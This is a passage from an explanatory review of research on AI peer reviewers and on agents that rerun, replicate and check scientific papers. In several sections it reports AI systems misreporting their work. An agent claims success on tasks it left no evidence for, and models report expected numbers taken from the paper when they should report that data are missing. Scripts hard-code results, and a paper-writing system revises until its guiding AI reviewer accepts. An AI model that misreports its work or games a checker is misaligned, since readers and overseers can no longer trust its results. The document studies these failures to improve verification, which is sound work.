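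The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two human reviewers. Since models also tend to share errors, a second AI reviewer is likely to add less than a second person. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more useful, because the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with people's only slightly more than people's criticisms overlapped with each other.

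The study provides no count of the errors that every reviewer missed, because scientists rated only the criticisms that reviewers made. The journals later published all 82 papers, so the study also provides little evidence about how AI reviewers treat a paper that deserves rejection. The ratings were also uncertain. When a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time.

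In May 2026, the researchers released a benchmark based on 78 of the papers, and newer models did not clearly do better on it. Its AI judge agrees with the scientists about as often as they agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the best human criticisms, and Opus 4.5 raised 38%. GPT-5.4 raised 27%, or 42% when allowed to make fifteen points. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what current models can do.

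Two other studies found a similar division of strengths. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) was closer in design to the old medical trials. It injected faults and counted how many of them automated verifiers detected. Given the execution logs, the verifiers detected nearly all failures in running the code but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. These results are not comparable with the 30% for human referees, because the faults were of a different kind and the verifiers had evidence that the referees did not.

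### Models that help human reviewers

A model can also give feedback on a person's review instead of reviewing the paper itself. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference. They assigned about half of its 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could suggest adding detail to a vague comment, point to a passage that already answered a question, or propose politer wording. The researchers designed it not to add criticisms of its own. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed out that the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

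Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. But the pairs came from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this figure describes the feedback at its most successful. Conferences accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that chance could easily explain.

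The trial is good evidence that a model can make reviews clearer, but it does not show that reviewers found more errors. The system was poorly suited to helping with that because it seldom pointed out that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper. The researchers required certainty and a quotation of the passage that proved the mistake.

Kim, Deng and colleagues studied reviewers' use of language models at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a policy that banned language models or one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their wording, but not to evaluate the work. The policy made almost no difference to verdicts. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by 0.01 points. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them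 very slightly higher.

In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 91.5% of those under the looser policy said they had used one. The violations weaken the comparison, but model use still differed widely between the groups. Limited help with reading and wording therefore seems not to have changed reviewers' decisions much, at least on average. Scores and acceptance rates can't show whether it changed how many errors they caught. A conference could test this by adding a few manuscripts with planted errors to each group.

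### Reviewers that prefer their own writing

A model may be too generous when it reviews a paper it wrote. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than others would. A model's preference for its own text is weak evidence of bias, because the text may be better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked for a cause of self-preference. They trained models to become better or worse at recognising the models' own summaries, and found that self-preference increased roughly linearly with this ability. The models they used, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and the summaries were much shorter than a paper.

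A fresh session of the same model may therefore be a less independent reviewer than it looks, even with no memory of writing the draft. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time did not reliably correct their mistakes when asked to review their own reasoning. Automated reviewers can also be manipulated by the text they review.

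### Reviews of machine-written papers

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that human reviewers gave the best of The AI Scientist's three workshop submissions scores of 6, 7 and 6, around the level needed for acceptance. The developers withdrew all three papers, as agreed beforehand. The scores show that a 2025 system could sometimes write a paper that experts would accept at a workshop, once people had picked the most promising drafts, but not that the experts checked the code or would have noticed incorrect results.

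A different reviewer applying a higher standard can reach a very different verdict. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used two AI reviewers to score three public papers by the same version of The AI Scientist. The papers averaged 2.0 and 2.5 out of 10.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers judged an agent's papers on questions they had studied themselves. The questions came from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agent could neither have memorised the answers nor found them online. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, a computing budget and the same starting point as the human teams, but no scientific help. It completed a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress, and the original authors rejected both. Repeating one of the two tasks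 with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But they had a great advantage over ordinary referees, because they knew which difficulties an answer had to overcome and could tell when a paper had avoided them. The researchers also read the agents' full logs and found that the agents had ignored some instructions, which a reader of the papers alone might have missed.

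ScientistTwo, a system from Google, has done much better at getting papers accepted. Nam and colleagues gave it problems from 107 papers that leading machine learning conferences had accepted, and it reported improving on the published method in 86 cases. It wrote a paper on each. It then sent its drafts to ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer, and responded to the reviews by running more experiments and revising the text. ScholarPeer eventually accepted 91.9% of the papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used to develop the system, accepted 72.1%.

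Nam and colleagues measured both acceptance rates for 49 of the papers after different numbers of revision rounds and found that the gap between the rates grew as revision went on.

| Rounds of review and revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer, which guided the revisions | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer, which did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| One | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| Two | 93.9% | 69.4% |

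After one round of revision, both AI reviewers accepted many more papers. Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that the revisions improved the work in general, which is plausible because they included new experiments. But the two reviewers may simply favor the same features. After the second round, only ScholarPeer's acceptance rate rose. The Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer papers, which could be chance. If the developers had measured success only with ScholarPeer, they would have counted the second round as an improvement too.

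The two reviewers also ranked ScientistTwo's papers and human papers differently. ScholarPeer gave an average score of 6.9 to 64 papers that ICML 2026 had selected as highlights, and 7.6 to the papers that ScientistTwo wrote on the same problems, in the 49 cases where it succeeded. The Stanford reviewer scored the human papers higher, at 6.1 against 5.7. Its scores are more independent of ScientistTwo, but it is not very reliable either. On the benchmark by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, only 60% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, and it raised 45% of the best criticisms made by human reviewers.

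Nine people also scored 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and judged them about as good as accepted human papers. This is stronger evidence than either AI reviewer's verdict, because the system had not revised its drafts to raise these people's scores. But nobody had counted the errors in the papers, and the developers ran the evaluation themselves. Human referees who miss most planted errors in human papers could easily give a good score to a machine-written paper with a serious fault.

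A referee who did not read the code could have praised a clear description of a method that the system had not used. Before a dedicated repair step, an audit found that the described method matched the code in only 39 of 50 papers, and that 19 of 1,840 references failed verification. After repairs, all 49 remaining papers matched and no reference failed. However, the repair agents were trying to pass the same checks, so the second result is less independent than the first.

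In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave autonomous systems research tasks based on outstanding papers from ICML 2025, leaving parts of each task unspecified. An automated review accepted ten of the 37 resulting manuscripts, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted manuscripts. Ten manuscripts are too few to estimate the false-pass rate precisely, but the result shows why readers should not take automated acceptance as a sign that every claim in a paper is supported.

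Acceptance rates can't show how many of ScientistTwo's wrong claims a reviewer would catch, because nobody knows which claims are wrong. Experimenters could plant errors in some of its papers, for instance by swapping two columns of a results table, and send those papers to human and AI reviewers. They would learn more from this than from another comparison of average scores.

### Can a system tell whether a result is new?

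Ding and colleagues examined 24 research agents and found that only 38% reported any way of checking novelty, though the two people who classified the systems agreed less often on this item than on whether the code was public. Other systems use a model's novelty ratings to guide their search. ScientistTwo, for example, gives each of its ideas a novelty score and tries the highest-scoring ones first.

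Finding an earlier version of a result mostly involves searching and comparing, so experimenters can test a tool's ability to do this by planting earlier versions for it to find. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) reports such a test. A retrieval tool found every exact copy, nearly all paraphrases and about three quarters of the results whose parts were spread across several papers, with no false alarms. If 40 of 100 results from an agent were already known in this scattered form and the other 60 were new, the tool would correctly reject about 30 and pass about 70 as new, including about ten, or one in seven, that were already known.

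A real literature is harder to search. The tool that Porto (2026) tested in *Beyond Correctness* failed to find an earlier source because the source was not in its index. A complete index would not be enough. In *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents searched more than three million papers and found under a tenth of the hard targets. Searching the full text worked clearly better than searching the open web, but the agents often failed to recognise a relevant result in a source they could read. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. For now, a failed search for an obscure result is weak evidence that the result is absent from the literature.

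People can also misjudge whether a new result is interesting. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), the same three researchers had experts carry out ideas from both sources. The model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher. An untested idea may score high on novelty partly because nobody has run into its problems yet.

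Even a correct verdict on novelty can come with a poor explanation. In *NovGauge*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models a paper and a possible earlier source and asked whether the two overlapped. The models judged this fairly well, and better for the problem a paper addressed than for the method it used. They rarely invented evidence, but the passages they quoted often didn't support the reasons they gave. Suppose a model correctly says that the finding about lamps and tomato seedlings is old, but quotes a passage about how much heat the lamps give off. A person who checks the quotation could reasonably conclude that the model was wrong and publish the finding as new. To avoid that, she would have to read the earlier paper herself, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

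## Reruns and replications by people and by agents

Referees and AI reviewers mostly judge what a paper says. Checking whether its numbers are right usually requires rerunning the analysis or collecting new data, and many published findings fail these checks. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that 36% of the psychology results it retested were statistically significant the second time. (The 39% given earlier is the share that the replication teams judged to have replicated.) In a similar project in experimental economics, the figure was 61%. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) tried to reproduce the computational results of a sample of papers from the journal *Science* and could do so for only 26%, partly because many authors did not supply usable data and code.

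### A randomised trial with 103 teams

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could take over some of this work. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published paper from economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose and run two robustness checks.

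Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the other 35, called "AI-led", people had to do everything through ChatGPT and had agreed not to read the paper, code or data themselves. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are both long out of date.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
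| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A team succeeded if it ran the original code and got numbers in line with the article. The organisers had already done this for every selected result, changing little more than file paths, so all 22 failures among the AI-led teams were false alarms. A journal that relied on such teams would have wrongly flagged most of these papers.

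The rules explain part of the gap. AI-led teams had to try ChatGPT's own Python environment first, although the original code was in Stata or R. If that failed, they could run only ChatGPT's code on their own computers. In later focus groups, participants described invented file paths, material too long for the model to process at once and repeated debugging. Someone who had read the code could have fixed many of these problems quickly. The 37% therefore measures the performance of a chatbot with people relaying messages to it, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues think it is probably a lower bound on what automation could do.

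The AI-assisted teams' results are harder to dismiss. These teams could do everything the human-only teams could, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the claims being tested). After adjustment for differences between the teams, the gap was about one error per team, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Automation bias would produce this pattern. But the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less tended to find fewer errors, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on over-reliance, though the difference could be due to chance. Focus group participants also said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no such gain.

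The average team in the trial missed 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. The adjusted differences imply that human-only teams missed about 78% and AI-led teams about 93%. Referees do about as badly with planted errors, but these teams had the code. Yet 94% of the human-only teams reproduced the selected results, so a successful reproduction is weak evidence that the underlying analysis is free of errors.

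### What newer agents can reproduce

Current agents can install software, run code and fix what breaks without a person relaying messages. Three studies tested such agents with progressively less material. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave them the original data and code. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave them the original paper and data but no code. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) gave the agent physics papers and some notes on the simulation software, and had it redo the calculations from scratch.

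| Study | Material | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and code of 54 social-science papers | Right answer to a question about the output | Claude Opus 4.6: 93.4% of 221 tasks; GPT-5.3-Codex: 62.1% |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Text and data of 169 social-science papers | Effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% |
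| Holtdirk and colleagues | The same | Same conclusion as the original | Claude Opus 4.7: 80% |
| Huang | Text of 111 computational-physics papers | Number within 5% of the published one | Claude Opus 4.6: 75.8% of 571 claims |

The first result is the closest to the 2024 trial, and the improvement is large even though the papers differ. To build the test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the paper every time. They dropped one question, for example, because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. Failures are therefore attributable to the agent, except on ten questions about missing data. This selection also makes the test easier than a journal's daily work, where packages are often incomplete. Scores also depend on whether one counts questions or papers. Claude answered every question correctly for 78.0%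 of papers, and Codex for 35.8%.

The agents failed in different ways. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, usually because it could not fix a missing software package or a file path. About a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong. Claude always gave an answer, so every one of its mistakes looked like a successful rerun. Codex may have scored lower partly because of its instructions. It scored 47.2% with the prompt written for Claude, and adding advice on fixing broken packages raised its score to 62.1%.

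Agents might also remember published results instead of calculating them. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles and authors from the files, Claude could fully identify only 11.1% of the papers. Claude and Codex both did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones. But on 28 social-science papers from CORE-Bench, an older test, both scored 100% when titles and authors were visible. Without them, Claude scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Anyone testing an agent on well-known papers should therefore hide the papers' identities.

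### Reanalysis without the code

Holtdirk and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the seedlings under the lamp are 2.4 centimetres taller on average and the standard deviation is 4 centimetres, d is 0.6. A reanalysis then matches at the strict tolerance if its d is between 0.55 and 0.65, a difference of 2.2 to 2.6 centimetres. An analyst who treats dead seedlings differently could easily miss that range and still agree that the lamp works. This is why the agent reached the original conclusion so much more often than the original number. At a looser tolerance of 0.20, it matched the original effect size in half of the studies.

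For 82 of the studies, people had also reanalysed the data, as part of the project with 457 analysts described earlier.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The 74% given earlier for the project is a share of all the individual reanalyses of the 100 papers, while the 83% here is a share of only 82 studies.

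The model's higher agreement with the original results does not show that it was the better analyst. People in the project could choose any approach they could defend, and some may have disagreed with the original for good reasons. The model was given the paper, including its results, and may have leaned towards them even though the prompt said not to copy them. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones and only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses. Yet it did almost as well with the methods section removed (24% within the strict tolerance across all studies) or with only the abstract (22%), so it was not simply following the original methods. Holtdirk and colleagues looked for signs that it had memorised the results and found none, but they can't rule out subtler help from training.

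### Reruns that turn up problems

In the physics study, each agent had a few hours per paper and decided which claims it could attempt. Claims that were too hard were not counted, so the 75.8% does not mean agents could reproduce three quarters of what the papers contained. Huang graded only six of the 111 reproductions as exact. The 5% tolerance is also loose for some quantities. Agents usually matched the spacing of atoms in a crystal to within 0.25%, but an error twenty times as large would still have passed.

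The reruns were more useful for exposing problems in the papers. Without being asked for criticism, the agents raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers. Of the 88 concerns, 85 came up only after the agent had run a calculation. For one material, tungsten disulphide, the agent calculated an energy splitting of 429 units, while the paper reported 571 and experiments give 400 to 410. The agent had also reproduced the paper's value for a related material to within 2%, which suggested that its method was sound.

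Huang concludes that such criticism comes from running calculations rather than from reading. The figure of 85 out of 88 is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because an agent told to reproduce a paper has little reason to object while reading it. An agent told to review the same papers might have noticed more. A concern also counted if it was about the paper rather than the agent's own calculation, whether or not it was correct.

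Huang then had agents study one of the papers in depth. The paper claims that transistors 5 nanometres long, made from two unusual materials, would meet the industry's performance targets, and it assumes that their electrical contacts have no resistance. After a person helped to repair some old software, an agent calculated how much contact resistance transistors of that length could have and still meet the targets. The limit was about a quarter of the lowest resistance measured for a contact of this type. The published reviews do not mention this point.

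### How an automated rerun works

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that checks machine-written papers against their code. The system first lists every number in the tables and results section, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a separate claim. In the lamp paper, it would list "12% taller" but could miss the unsupported claim about yields, which has no number.

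The next step is to obtain the data and code, which is often possible for machine-generated findings: 83% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined had released their code. FabScore's agent reads the code and any stored logs, and looks for conflicts with the paper. If that does not settle a claim, the agent installs the software it needs and runs the experiment. Some designs divide this work more strictly. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), one agent must finish planning before it may change anything. It then prepares the software, runs the calculation and extracts the result in separate phases, which makes it easier to see where a run went wrong.

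The agent then compares its number with the published one. The tolerance for a match has to be at least as wide as the variation between valid runs, but a wide tolerance lets more errors through. Converting results to a common scale can also introduce errors. In nine runs by Holtdirk and colleagues, the agent mislabeled one kind of test statistic as another, and the conversion turned a value of 15 into an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. An effect that large is obviously wrong, but a similar mistake that turned 0.3 into 0.4 could easily go unnoticed.

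Finally, FabScore gives each claim one of six verdicts. If a claim has several faults, the verdict is based on the earliest one in the experiment. The table shows how the verdicts apply to the lamp paper and how often each occurred among 6,978 claims from 144 machine-written papers.

| Verdict | In the lamp paper | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The script compares the real heights and gives 12% | 50.0% |
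| Data fabrication | The script invents heights instead of loading the spreadsheet | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The script has "12%" typed into it and compares nothing | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The script gives 7% | 3.0% |
| No code files | No script for this comparison exists | 28.8%, with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | A script exists but does not settle the matter | |

"Fabrication" here means any mismatch between the paper and its code or results. It includes ordinary bugs and does not imply an intention to deceive, though some cases still look bad. One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. The script added random noise to a preset rate of 0.85 without making any attempts. Rerunning it would have produced much the same number, so a check that only compared outputs would have passed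 the claim.

In FabScore, reading revealed 86% of the 206 result fabrications, which contradicted logs already in the folder, and reruns revealed about 10%. In Huang's study, reruns revealed more than reading did, presumably because those agents had no code or logs to read.

Mismatch rates varied widely between sources. FabScore found mismatches in 0.4% of the claims from FARS, a 2026 research system, and in 13.9% of those from The AI Scientist, which used 2024 models. The highest rate, 53.6%, was in papers rejected from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. In the conference's accepted papers, 11.7% of claims had a mismatch and another 68.5% could not be checked. At least one mismatch appeared in 16 of the 27 accepted papers. The conference's AI reviewers, which relied mainly on the text, missed more than 85% of the mismatches that FabScore found.

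Six people with experience in AI research checked the mismatches that FabScore reported in 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 270 of 337 when it ran on GPT-5.4. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose Claude because it raised fewer false alarms. But GPT-5.4 found nearly twice as many real mismatches in the same papers, so Claude missed at least 128 of them unless the two models divided the results into claims very differently. Nobody looked for mismatches among the claims that FabScore had passed, and its overall rate of 21.2% is probably too low.

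### Why a failed rerun need not mean a false claim

When a check fails, the checker may be at fault. The AI-led teams failed on results that the organisers had reproduced, and Codex failed on code that worked when run by hand. Huang's early agents often abandoned calculations, wrongly concluding that the software could not do them, until he added two short text files of instructions. An unfavourable verdict is more credible if the checker has first reproduced a result known to be correct, as the agent did with the sister material of tungsten disulphide. *PRBench* (2026) applies this principle in a test of 30 tasks from 11 areas of physics by having experts reproduce every paper before an agent tries.

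A rerun can also fail because the question has more than one defensible answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data but often disagreed across runs about whether the data supported it. Agents told to be sceptical and agents told to look for confirmation differed by 34 to 66 percentage points in how often they found support. In a similar test by Holtdirk and colleagues, instructions changed the share of close matches by only four points. This may be because their agents had the original paper to anchor them, though the two studies also measured different things.

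*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) argues that sound analyses can reach opposite conclusions. An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and those 137 still disagreed. Their soundness is less certain, because the human and AI reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, which could hide a coding mistake, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The main point still holds, since people with the same data also disagree, but some of the disagreement between these analyses may come from errors that no reviewer could see.

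For these reasons, someone has to judge whether a different answer matters. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents looked for alternative analyses that would change a published medical finding, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored how serious each change was. A medical expert on the team then examined ten of the highest-scoring cases. In two, the alternative was probably harder to defend than the original, in seven it only slightly qualified the published conclusion, and one case remained unresolved. Ten cases judged by one coauthor can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that most changes flagged this way would waste the time of anyone who took them at face value.

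A single rerun is also a poor basis for clearing a paper. In the same study, alternative choices affected 55 findings, but for 41 of these only one analyst noticed the effect, and different analysts mostly caught different findings. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) analyses directional claims from 306 papers, but each paper only once, and lists as a limitation that other agents might have produced different results.

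Judging whether a paper is reproducible also seems harder than rerunning code that works. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), an agent receives a paper, its data and code, and a list of its main findings, and rates how well the findings reproduce on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of the papers reproduce badly. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent got 36.6% right, while guessing would get about 25%. Newer models may do much better, but a high score on SocSci-Repro-Bench is not evidence that they do, because nearly all of its answers are reproducible by design.

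### When an agent reports success

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested whether people could rely on an agent's own statement that it had finished a task. The agent, which used the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was given eight small machine learning tasks and told to reflect on its work and criticise it. It reported success on all eight. Chen then searched a program that logs experiments for a record of each run and the files it should have produced, and found the required evidence for none of them.

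The experiment shows that the agent's success messages gave a reader nothing to check. It does not show that all eight results were wrong, because logging was optional and the agent may have done some of the work without leaving a record.

Before a run, Chen's system, EviBound, rejects plans that don't specify which records and files will prove success. After the run, it looks for those records and files. With both checks, seven of eight tasks passed, and EviBound blocked the other because its plan contained placeholder values. With only the second check, five or six passed (Chen gives both numbers) and two lacked evidence. Chen counts those two as hallucinations, but the second check had already stopped them from passing as successes. The first check therefore helped mainly by making the agent repair its plans early.

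Each version ran once, which Chen argues is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent could log its work on one run and not on the next. A record is also limited evidence that a result is real. The script that added noise to 0.85 could have produced a finished run, a log and a results file, and EviBound would have accepted them if the number fell in the expected range.

SocSci-Repro-Bench is a better, though small, test of false success. Ten of its questions lacked the necessary data, so the right answer was "No Data". Claude and Codex both got all ten right in each of three runs when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper, Claude's accuracy on these questions fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. Claude failed to report the missing data in 11 of 30 attempts. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper.

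In another version, the researchers also told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the paper's. Accuracy on the ten questions was then 70% for Claude and 60% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to this wording, but Claude's accuracy had fallen at least as much when it was given the paper without the added instruction. The wording does seem to have lowered Codex's accuracy.

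Agents use the paper to work out which files to run and in what order, so hiding it makes the work harder to complete. Codex failed to complete the work for 27.0% of papers without access to the paper and 5.6% with it. A sensible compromise would be to give the agent the methods but withhold the paper's results until it has submitted its own.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

Reruns need the original data, which often can't be obtained. Holtdirk and colleagues began their selection with 251 studies whose results they could put on a common scale, then dropped 61 because the data were unavailable or private. Replication does not need the original data, but it is slow, and for a laboratory finding someone has to repeat the experiment.

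DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the SCORE programme to test whether people and algorithms could estimate in advance how much confidence a published claim deserves. The programme sampled more than 3,000 social and behavioural science articles published between 2009 and 2018. Some participants identified claims in the articles, and others evaluated those claims independently. Holtdirk and colleagues took their studies from this collection. For some studies the original data were missing, so the agent had to use data from a later replication. It recovered the original effect less often for these studies, as one would expect if the effects were weaker in new data.

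The accuracy of replication predictions means little without knowing what share of the studies replicated. Someone who predicted failure for every study in the 2015 psychology project would have been right 64% of the time. The models by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi discussed earlier were right 65% to 78% of the time, but on other sets of studies, so their accuracy has to be judged against the replication rates in those sets.

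Suppose that 36% of 1,000 findings would replicate, and that a predictor correctly classifies 75% of those that would and 75% of those that wouldn't. It would label 270 of the first group and 160 of the second as replicable, so 63% of the findings with that label would replicate, compared with 16% of the rest. This is accurate enough to help decide which findings to test first, but far too inaccurate to justify accepting findings without a test.

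Machine-generated findings would probably be harder to predict. A model trained on human papers may rely on features such as sample size or cautious wording, which could mean something different in an agent's paper. Holtdirk and colleagues also warn that authors could adjust their papers to pass automated checks. An agent with access to the predictor could adjust a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The predictor's accuracy on human papers would then be of little help in judging the findings that reached readers.

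## Case reports from laboratories and machine learning research

To check whether a crystal exists or a drug works, someone has to make the crystal or give the drug to living cells and then interpret the measurements, because rerunning a script cannot settle either question. With some of the best-known machine-generated findings in chemistry and biology, nobody had done the experiment, software misread its results, or the announcement went beyond what the experiment had tested.

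### Predicted crystals and the meaning of "new"

Google DeepMind built GNoME, an AI model, to predict which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals. In 2023 the company announced more than two million new structures, which it called the equivalent of almost 800 years of knowledge. It considered about 380,000 of them promising enough to make in a laboratory.

GNoME's 380,000 predicted structures had passed a check by another calculation, which estimates a crystal's energy and compares it with the energies of competing compounds made from the same elements. If no mixture of those compounds has a lower energy, the crystal should not break down into them. However, the calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make one. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that GNoME can find real compounds. But those are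 only about 0.2% of the total, and chemists had chosen to make them for their own reasons, so the rest could easily do worse.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two chemists at the University of California, examined a random sample of DeepMind's predictions. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor*, they had not yet found a truly novel compound, and many of the structures were simple adaptations of known materials. They did not reject the method, but said that chemists needed to examine its results much more closely. DeepMind replied that it had checked every compound for novelty, and that a structure should not be dismissed because it resembles a known one, since chemists found many useful materials, including some in phones and sunscreen, by swapping a single atom.

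The two sides seem to mean different things by "new". Suppose a model takes a known crystal and replaces its sodium with potassium. If no database lists the result, it is new in one sense, but a chemist who would have expected it to exist learns little from it. Because the sample was random, Cheetham and Seshadri's verdict is evidence about the predictions they did not read, if one accepts their standard of novelty. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not settle which standard to use.

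### A real experiment with a weak reading

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes its own samples. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements.

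The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between the layers. A scan of a powder therefore gives a curve with peaks, and the software looks for known or predicted crystals whose calculated curves add up to the measured one. A good match does not always identify the compound, because different crystals can have nearly the same curve. For example, the target may contain two metals in strict alternation, while a known compound has the same metals scattered at random over the same positions. The average spacing is almost identical, so the main peaks coincide, and only a few extra peaks, often weak, would show that the metals alternate. If those peaks are missing and the software ignores their absence, it will wrongly report that the target was made.

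Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that this kind of mistake was common in the A-Lab's results. After checking every product, they concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had mistaken for the ordered versions that computer models predicted. They judged that automated analysis of such X-ray data was not yet reliable. The A-Lab's developers defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but conceded that a person could analyse the data better.

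The critics disputed the software's identification of the compounds from the measured curves, but not that the robots had made real powders and taken real measurements. Repeating the synthesis and analysing the new curves with the same software would probably have led to the same mistake. The critics were able to find the problem by reanalysing the published curves, without making the powders again. Before the next run, the laboratory could test its software on powders that people have already identified, including disordered ones, and measure how often it gives the wrong name.

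### A drug that works in a dish

Robin, a research agent from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Robin searched the literature for a candidate drug, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. People did the laboratory work. The drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

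Robin's hypothesis was that a drug might slow the disease by making cells at the back of the eye engulf more of the debris they normally take in from the light-sensing cells. In the test, cultured cells engulfed more when given ripasudil. Ghareeb and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

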